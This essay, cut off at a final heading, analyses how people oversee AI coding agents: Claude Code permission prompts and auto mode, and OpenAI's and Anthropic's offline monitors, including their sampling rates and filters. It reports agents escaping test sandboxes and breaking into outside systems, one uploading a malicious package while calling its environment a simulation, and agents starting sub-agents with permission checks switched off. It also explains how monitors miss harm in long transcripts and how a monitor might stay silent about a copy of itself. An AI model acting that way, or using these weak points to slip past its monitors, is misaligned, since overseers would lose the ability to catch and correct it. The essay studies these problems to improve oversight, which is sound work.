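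Even early on, about five testers in six approved the command, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some may never have read the prompts. Others may not have expected anything dangerous among so many harmless commands, much as radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, which doesn't by itself show whether they read them. Anthropic compares this with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents one before starting work. Users do push back when they have something substantial to read. But the two rates would differ even if everyone read every prompt, because the option for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and many people presumably choose it to improve a plan that was mostly fine.

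Some prompts also give users too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the prompt lacked the information needed for an informed decision. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user who approves it approves whatever that file contains, and even an alert user would have to open the file to find out what that is.

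*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign that people become stricter when they get fewer prompts, as they should if fatigue were the main problem. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Others saw only ten actions, because an AI model had already approved eight harmless ones, and they blocked 53.9%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

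Participants in a third group in Yan's experiment set their own rules in advance. Most chose "ask me first" for nearly everything, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that overreached. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Yan's participants still did far better than Anthropic's testers. They faced at most 18 decisions, written in plain language, and overreach was common. The overreach was also milder than a dangerous shell command, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the contrast suggests that the form and number of the prompts had a lot to do with how poorly Anthropic's testers did.

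### Weak points in the evidence

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to hope for this result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It published the counts used in the table above, but nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

The testers also had nothing at stake. A developer will probably read a command that would delete their own database more carefully than a tester would in a borrowed environment, although the difference may shrink after fifty prompts in an afternoon. And the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment is weaker evidence about commands that are dangerous only in context, where people may know things that the classifier doesn't.

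Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a bigger problem. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for harm, on a scale where 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The model found harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. There was a gap at every level of severity.

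But it included only sessions that its own safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and exactly 63 of each contain serious harm. The pipeline flags all of the harmful ones, along with some harmless ones:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 937 | 2,562 |
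| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode could look more than twice as safe without preventing anything if, for example, the pipeline also flagged sessions in which the classifier had stopped a dangerous attempt. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The grading may also be biased, because a model similar to the classifier could overlook the same kinds of harm. The comparison therefore adds little to the evidence from the experiment, though these problems don't show that the real difference is zero.

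Outside specialists got harmful actions past the classifier in 12% of their synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it, and in 7% afterwards. In August, Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He also pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands the classifier allowed, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden malicious instructions.

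### What developers watch instead

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle coding agents' requests. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, had stopped reading the requests.

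Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. This matters for any permission system that learns from users' past decisions. A model trained on the testers' clicks would have learned to approve most of the dangerous commands.

Developers do pay attention at other points. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, described how they supervised agents in 2025. They set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent work. Many assumed that the agent had followed the plan, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from its plan, and code can pass its tests and still have errors that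 nobody thought to test for.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour when a model classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

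People seem to give up more manual approval as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works only if the user is watching, and the studies differ on how many are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents at work, whereas the 17 developers mostly gave their agents small tasks and waited for the result.

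### What the user gained and lost

Auto mode can be read as repairing a check that users had come to perform by reflex. By June 2026, before the default changed, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the approval prompts switched off, and nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to approve certain shell commands in advance. For these users, the realistic alternative to the classifier was often no check at all. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on, so it checks some commands that users had stopped checking.

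On the other reading, auto mode took away the user's view of what the agent does. Even a user who approves every permission prompt may notice from the prompts that the agent has started working on the payroll database. The user may also know something that the classifier can't take into account because nobody typed it into the session, for example that a colleague is still using the server Claude is about to shut down. The classifier will enforce a typed instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload the changes), but the instruction may disappear when the software condenses the earlier part of a long session. Anthropic advises users to write a fixed rule if they need a guarantee.

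Anthropic sells the agent and now also supplies the selector that decides which actions need a human, and it decides how many interruptions are too many. Every block slows the product down, but a disaster would hurt Anthropic far more than a block would, so its interests partly overlap with the user's.

For the typical user, the evidence favours the first reading. A person who stops only one dangerous command in seven was gaining little from reviewing the commands they no longer see. The second reading fits careful users and high-stakes work better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. However, auto mode is on by default, so users have to recognise beforehand that a task is high-stakes.

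Users can, however, write rules that force a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. A team could require approval for anything that changes its live website, and get three prompts a week instead of a hundred a day. This suits how people review requests, since 76.6% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A sandbox also helps by limiting the damage from a command that both the classifier and the user let through.

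Over half of those surveyed also wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done. Few people will read a complete log, but Anthropic's figures suggest a way to shorten it. In the test before the launch, the second look cleared some actions that the quick check would have blocked. These made up about 8% of all ordinary actions and about 10% of overreaching ones. Those overreaching actions were more than half of the ones the classifier missed. A log of only these overturned blocks would be less than a tenth as long as the full list of ordinary actions and would still contain most of the misses. This estimate is rough because the test included only 52 overreaching actions, and the log would omit misses that passed the quick check.

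## AI companies' monitors for their own agents

Claude Code's classifier checks an action before it happens. OpenAI and Anthropic also use other monitors internally to review what their own agents have already done. Employees at both companies give agents a good deal of internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. A *misaligned* agent, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could sabotage that work.

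*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls this kind of monitoring *offline* because it flags suspicious transcripts afterwards instead of stopping anything in real time. People then decide what to do about the flagged transcripts. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about their monitoring systems.

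### OpenAI's thousand alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor received the whole transcript, including everything the agent saw and its written reasoning. It covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic inside the company, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. It graded what it found by severity, and the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

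IT Brief UK reports the results of the first five months:

| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Read by the monitor | tens of millions |
| Graded as moderately severe and sent to people | about 1,000 |
| Real conversations graded at the highest severity | 0 |

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, people saw one transcript in 30,000, or about seven a day. Many of these came from OpenAI staff testing the system with deliberate misbehaviour.

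The monitor found agents working around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet and writing text meant to manipulate their users. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or of *scheming*, in which a model pursues hidden aims of its own.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic described its system in an alignment risk update in April 2026, and an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers it again in August. It uses two monitors. One, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the agent wrote at a given step. The other, which had moved to Opus 4.8 by August, also reads what led up to that step. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the share of internal traffic that each one checked:

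| Monitor | Traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Steps with written reasoning, in the most common agent programs | 100% |
| Output only | Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Full context | Actions that could have an impact, in the most common coding programs | 25% |
| Full context | Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Full context | Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

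The full-context monitor also reads whatever the output-only monitor flags.

A 25% sample of actions reaches more than 25% of runs, because an agent usually takes many actions in one run. If each action has a 25% chance of selection, the chance that the monitor checks a run of n actions at least once is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 68% for four actions and 94% for ten. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a run of ten actions has only a 2% chance of being checked. In the common agent programs, roughly half of the text reached the full-context monitor at some point.

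In April the full-context monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags as likely false alarms, leaving about five for every 10,000 items read. A summarization tool picked out the most worrying cases, and Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from both monitors.

Anthropic's 50 a week comes to about 1,100 in five months, close to OpenAI's total. But the two numbers probably measure different things. OpenAI's total depends on how many transcripts the monitor graded as serious, so it should rise if the agents behave worse. Anthropic's number was about 50 a week in both April and August, which suggests that it mostly reflects how much the researchers can read.

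### Flagged, then filtered out

In its April update, Anthropic reports one small test of the second stage. Staff added five transcripts to a day's ordinary traffic, all from an internal exercise in which people had staged attacks. The second stage forwarded four of them. With only five transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic had not run a similar test on flags from the output-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real problems they removed.

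The second stage also dropped two real incidents that Anthropic would have liked to see. Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that employees were using internally, had twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage concentrated on behavior that could lead to catastrophe.

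By August the filter seems to have become stricter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold, compared with roughly 20-fold in April. In two of the tests, it also removed most of the real problems the first stage had caught. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably tolerable if the losses are random, since enough cases would still get through. It would be much worse if the filter always dropped the same kind of case.

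Still, the pipeline found several cases of dishonesty that nobody at Anthropic had noticed, as well as some of Mythos Preview's most dangerous actions. Without the filter, the researchers would have had thousands of false alarms to read and would have missed most of these too.

Human reviewers can also dismiss a valid flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening in a related system, which checks the tasks used to train models. Automated monitors flagged some tasks as flawed, for example because a model could cheat on them. Reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

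### Multiplying the stages

A harmful transcript has to pass through every stage of monitoring before anyone acts on it. Suppose the full-context monitor reads a sample of 50% of the relevant traffic and flags 87% of the harmful transcripts it reads. The second stage passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive. The first three numbers are in line with Anthropic's published ones, and the last is invented. Reviewers would then recognise about 31% of the harmful transcripts in that traffic, although no stage after sampling misses more than a fifth of those it receives.

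Anthropic reasonably expects that a model which misbehaved seriously would usually do so more than once, and the company needs to catch it only once to start an investigation. If each of five incidents had an independent 31% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be about 85%.

That works only if the chances are independent. If all five incidents happen where there is no monitoring, the chance of catching any of them is zero. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes such a case. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged or monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

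People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If an agent had quietly copied something instead of deleting it, people might never have noticed.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In April the monitoring had not covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or most evaluations, which had separate and less complete checks. The company later identified evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, as the gap in its security work.

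### Employees' reports as a yardstick

OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported through other channels, and found more, according to IT Brief UK. Employees noticed the reported incidents without the monitor's help, so the comparison gives evidence about the monitor's recall while avoiding the worst form of verification bias.

But it measures recall on the incidents that employees notice, which are likely to be the obvious ones. Suppose that agents misbehave in 1,000 transcripts, blatantly in 100 and subtly in 900:

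| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving transcripts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reported by employees and flagged | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The monitor has flagged 20 out of 20 reported incidents, a perfect result, and its recall is 19%. GovAI makes the same objection.

Counting interval cancers has a similar limitation, since it leaves out slow-growing tumours. But tumours tend to cause symptoms eventually, whereas an employee may never find out that an agent weakened a test in a file nobody opens. People will presumably notice even less as they leave agents alone with longer tasks.

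The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported ten incidents and the monitor had flagged all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of incidents like these. If it had flagged all of 100 reported incidents, the limit would be 3%.

Employee reports are more useful when they include an incident the monitor missed, because even one would give OpenAI a concrete case to investigate. If the monitor caught every incident that employees reported, that mainly rules out a very bad monitor.

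### None at the highest severity

OpenAI's monitor assigns the severity grades, so "none at the highest severity" means that it gave no real conversation the highest grade. The agents may not have schemed. It is also possible that one did and the monitor didn't flag it, in which case the transcript is among the tens of millions that nobody read. Or the monitor may have flagged the conversation but graded it as moderate. That mistake would do less damage, because people review the moderate cases and can correct the grade.

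A monitor's grade depends partly on how it interprets the agent's behavior, and a milder interpretation leads to a lower grade. In one incident, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually started replying with instructions to delete login keys and ignore the developer's rules. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate anyone. Some readers disagreed and thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. A monitor has to choose between such interpretations without asking anyone.

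How reassuring the zero is depends on the monitor's recall for scheming. If there were k scheming transcripts, and the monitor recognised each one with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of no alert at the top level would be (1 − r)ᵏ. The table gives the largest k for which that chance is still at least 5%:

| Recall for scheming | Cases that could exist without a single top-level alert |
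|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Even at 10% recall, 28 cases among tens of millions of transcripts would be a very low rate. Finding no cases is therefore good evidence that blatant scheming wasn't common in OpenAI's coding traffic, provided the monitor had at least some ability to recognise it. If the monitor cannot recognise a particular kind of scheming, its recall for that kind is zero, and the result sets no upper limit on how common that kind was.

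### Long transcripts

A monitor's recall also depends on how much it has to read. The transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, several novels' worth of text, while most earlier tests of monitors used fewer than 100,000. Anthropic tried its full-context monitor on 20 hard test cases and then added long stretches of harmless work around them:

| Test cases | Caught when the monitor answers at once | Caught when it reasons first |
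|---|---|---|
| Original length | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |

The bottom row probably understates how well Anthropic's system works. In practice, the monitor checks a long run at many points, so it often sees a harmful action soon after it happens. On a broader and easier set of cases, the reasoning version still caught 87% when 400,000 harmless tokens came first.

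Other companies' models have the same weakness. In another experiment, researchers put 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before the dangerous part of a transcript. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous actions two to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. All three did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of the transcript.

Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped it catch obvious ones, but not subtle ones with harmless work before and after them. Extra reasoning usually helped, as did checking a run at more points, though this takes more compute because the monitor rereads the earlier part each time. Training a model specifically for monitoring had mixed results, and one training set made it worse on the more realistic test.

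OpenAI's monitor used GPT-5.4 and receives whole transcripts. OpenAI may well have ways to compensate for long transcripts, but high recall on short tests is weak evidence that the monitor catches incidents in a run that lasted all day. An employee is also unlikely to have watched such a run closely, so the monitor and the employees may miss the same incidents. This makes their agreement on the reported incidents even less informative.

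### Would a model report a copy of itself?

OpenAI's use of its latest model to monitor agents raised an obvious objection, which readers put to the company in March. If the model does start to scheme, a copy of it may decide not to report the scheme. Spelled out, the worry has four premises:

1. The agent misbehaves because of an aim that the model has, and not because of a mistake.
2. The monitor, as a copy of the same model, has the same aim.
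3. The monitor understands that staying silent would serve this aim.
4. It can stay silent without anyone finding out.

The two copies could coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could work out what the other was likely to do. In the same way, twins who share a secret might both deny it when questioned separately.

The first premise is the one for which OpenAI has the most evidence, and it points the other way. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring replied that the main problem they see is an obsession with completing the task, or with appearing to. A copy with that obsession, given the task of finding misbehaviour, has no reason to protect the agent. (It might even report too much.)

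OpenAI relies largely on the monitor to learn how its agents misbehave. If the monitor were hiding a different kind of misbehaviour, its reports would look the same. Employees' reports provide some independent confirmation, mostly of obvious incidents.

The second premise is less certain than it sounds. Copies have identical weights (the numbers that training produces), but a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and situation. A model that cheats when it is stuck on a coding problem may not cheat when it reads someone else's code. Long-term aims that hold in every situation would be more dangerous, but neither company has reported finding any in its production models.

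The fourth premise requires a monitor that reasons in writing to notice a problem and omit it from both its reasoning and its verdict. Anthropic analysed a number of its monitors' reasoning traces and believes they include what the monitors notice. This gives some reassurance about current models, but it depends on the written reasoning continuing to reflect the monitors' actual reasoning.

### Leniency without a plot

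A monitor can be lenient toward a copy of itself even if none of the four premises holds. The closest evidence comes from Khullar and colleagues, who found that models were lenient mainly toward actions in their own earlier turn of the conversation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors instead get the agent's transcript as a document to judge, so this bias may be small in their systems. It would be a bigger problem if a company asked an agent to review its own work at the end of the same session.

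Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. This finding is harder to dismiss because it did not depend on how the conversation was arranged. However, the judges were grading answers rather than looking for sabotage, so the size of the effect may be quite different in monitors.

Anthropic tested for leniency more directly. It created scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might be inclined to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of the same model, and observed nothing concerning. This is weak evidence, as Anthropic more or less concedes. The samples were small, and the scenarios were written by an AI and probably not very realistic. Another Claude model did most of the grading, so the result also depends on that model not being lenient.

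Anthropic's manual checks are more convincing. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading training and evaluation transcripts that Claude models had scored. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by keyword search, or by other methods that ignored the scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed, and no sign that a model had deliberately tampered with the scores. Tens of hours of reading is enough to find a common problem, but the researchers could easily have missed a rare one.

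A better test would give the monitor equally harmful transcripts from copies of itself and from another company's model. If it flagged 90% of the other model's transcripts and 70% of its copies', the difference would measure its leniency toward its copies, whatever the cause.

### The strongest monitor, or a different one

The OpenAI researcher accepted that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to watch for and measure it, but thought that, on balance, the most powerful models were the best monitors for now. OpenAI also runs several monitors, including older models, over every transcript.

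A good argument for this arrangement is that monitors will certainly make mistakes, while collusion is so far hypothetical, so it makes sense to start with the model that makes the fewest. A much weaker monitor may not understand what a stronger agent is doing. Anthropic accepted some of that risk in April, when Opus 4.6 was reading the transcripts of the considerably more capable Mythos Preview.

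Older models are useful mainly where they disagree with the newest one. If an older model flags a transcript that GPT-5.4 passes, the flag may be a false alarm, or GPT-5.4 may have missed a real problem or deliberately not reported it. Someone has to read at least a sample of these disagreements to find out. If the newest model can dismiss the older models' flags, adding the older models achieves little.

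An older model from the same company isn't fully independent either. Companies often train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which could pass on the larger one's faults. Another company's model would be less likely to share those faults, but using it would send internal transcripts to a competitor unless the model could run on the first company's computers. However, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same errors.

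### What outsiders can work out

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published information how well either system works overall. It recommends that companies publish the share of traffic they monitor for each type of use, the share of staged attacks that reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Anthropic already publishes sampling rates and some results for its second stage, so it is closer to meeting these recommendations than OpenAI is.

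GovAI adds that the staged attacks have to resemble what a misaligned model would really do, which may be the hardest part. A staff member at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's pipeline. Some methods got past it, and Anthropic has since blocked a few of them. Anthropic's monitors caught between 72% and 100% of most sets of AI-written attacks, so a company could give a flattering but accurate figure by choosing which set to report.

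METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that their review was fairly lightweight and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

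Anthropic gave the reviewers its account of the monitoring but not the transcripts, so they could find a bad argument or a missing test but not a harmful transcript that the pipeline had discarded. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews. Even a few hundred transcripts, drawn at random from those flagged and then discarded, would let reviewers estimate what the second stage removes.

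## How Anthropic searched its own records in 2026

Outside reviewers can read Anthropic's transcripts only if the company shares them, but until the summer of 2026 Anthropic had not reviewed all of its evaluation transcripts either. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts from the others afterwards. In July, Anthropic went back to its records because of news from a competitor.

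### Three incidents in two days

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model runs without the usual safeguards against hacking so that the tests can measure what it can do.

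Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the second day Anthropic had identified three incidents. In each one, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

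The three incidents came from six runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so Anthropic needed some way to choose which ones to read. It used AI agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

Nobody had noticed the three incidents before, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know the connection was open. The people who ran the evaluations presumably saw mainly whether Claude had solved each exercise. Routine monitoring was unlikely to catch the incidents, since Anthropic sampled 0.2% of the traffic in which they occurred, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything either.

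### The transcripts that the search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent review of the incidents, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed, which included a fourth incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dates it to January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. This was about three months before the earliest incident known in July, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

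Anthropic found the gap because it had to assemble transcripts for METR, and the discovery didn't depend on METR reading them. TD Bank similarly learned the size of its gap while preparing to replace its software.

The missed runs seem to have been left out of the 141,006 rather than misjudged. If so, the agents could have judged all 141,006 perfectly and still missed the fourth incident. This was a gap in coverage, like TD Bank's, and testing the agents' judgment would not have revealed it.

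### From 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million

Anthropic then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which it describes in an alignment assessment of 9 September. The transcripts included all those from the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents that other agents had started.

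| Stage | What it did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| First scan | Looked for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses | 9.2 million transcripts |
| Second scan | Claude reviewed those transcripts | The four known incidents, and nothing else as serious |

People could not have done the second scan. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at two minutes each would take one person about 170 working years, and two minutes is very little time for runs like these, in which Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours.

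The search found all four incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. But a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, and all of them came from evaluations by the same partner. Other kinds of incident might leave different traces, which the search could miss.

The first scan also set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude did not review. Reading a random sample of those would help less than usual because break-ins are so rare. If people read 3,000 and found nothing, up to 0.1% of the rest, or over 470,000 transcripts, could still contain an incident.

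Network logs, in which computers record their outside connections, would be a better check on the first scan. Anthropic could list every run whose machine had connected to the internet and see whether the scan had flagged it. This would work even if the transcript contained no internet address, and it wouldn't depend on what the model wrote, but someone would need to have kept the logs. In its July account, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

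In a narrower check, Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The monitors found several mistakes in how staff had set up the isolated environments. Models had exploited some of these mistakes, but none had compromised an outside system. Anthropic has also added a classifier to high-risk evaluations. If a model tries aggressively to escape the test environment, or unexpectedly has internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

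### The monitor that believed the agent

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning.

In July Anthropic largely accepted that description. It judged the three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that nothing it touched was real. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

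Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence suggested more strongly that it was on the real internet, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When asked follow-up questions, it was also more willing to admit possible harm if it had been told that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

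The company also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors, which can block an action | Caught this behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers from the released model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's auto mode classifier | Would have blocked two of the three |
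| New offline monitors, which read the agent's reasoning | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The offline monitors look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. To recognise recklessness, a monitor has to decide whether anything real is at stake, and this one concluded from the agent's reasoning that nothing was. If this monitor had selected the records in July, it would have left out the incident that Anthropic considers the worst of the three. People at Anthropic first read the reasoning in a similar way, but they had the transcript and could reconsider.

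Three incidents are too few to estimate how often this would happen. But Anthropic had designed these monitors with such incidents in mind, so the test probably makes them look better than they are.

Mythos 5 seems to have written a justification for carrying on, and the monitor accepted it too. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents. The monitoring could go wrong without the agent planning to deceive the monitor or the monitor being a copy with a secret aim.

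In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the agent's tool results, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent had been during the run. A possible remedy is for a company to have one model judge from the tool results alone whether the environment is real, and give that verdict to the monitor that reads the reasoning.

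Removing the reasoning altogether would probably be a mistake, because Tian and colleagues found that monitors usually caught more malicious tasks when they could read it. Auto mode's classifier never reads the agent's explanations, and it would still have let one of the three incidents through.

Written reasoning also needs to be treated with care because a model can learn to write what a grader would like to read when its reasoning affects its reward. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that this effect on reward occurred accidentally in 2.7% of Mythos 5's training episodes. There is no evidence that it contributed to this incident, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

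### One setting for blocking and logging

Anthropic's August risk report describes two further failures, neither of which involved hacking. The first concerns the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

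Classifiers should have stopped the models on the contractor platforms from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations. Staff who looked for flags from these platforms would have found none, whether or not a contractor had asked a dangerous question.

If the setting had turned off only the blocking, the flags would have continued. A later review flagged 1,197 transcripts from those eleven months, or about 25 a week, so somebody would probably have asked why the models had answered. A company can prevent this failure fairly easily by giving logging its own setting.

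The Next Web doesn't report what led Anthropic to the setting. In the same month, April 2026, Anthropic learned of a different problem on these platforms only through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

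Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything people had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous answers to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

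Reading some of the red-teaming transcripts made sense, because red-teaming would have been excellent cover for misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. But 30 transcripts is a small sample, and even if none of them contained misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 still could.

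The Next Web's account mentions no sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Without one, nobody can estimate how many dangerous conversations the model missed. Because such conversations are so rare, the red-teaming exercises offer a more practical test than a random sample, since Anthropic knows that the people in them were asking for dangerous content. Anthropic could estimate the model's recall from the share of those conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged, at least for requests like a red-teamer's.

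Anthropic's main argument that the gap did little harm is based on conversation length. It believes that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, and most conversations on the platforms were short. Software can measure the length of every conversation, flagged or not, so this evidence also covers the conversations that weren't reviewed. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic also checked whether anyone had returned to the subject in many short conversations.

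Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about. It had not considered the contractor platforms in its first risk report, in February 2026, and has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic has already found another control that had failed without triggering an alarm. Filters meant to keep a set of transcripts of a misbehaving model out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. Staff discovered this only when they investigated a recent model's odd behaviour.

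### Three days of normal scores

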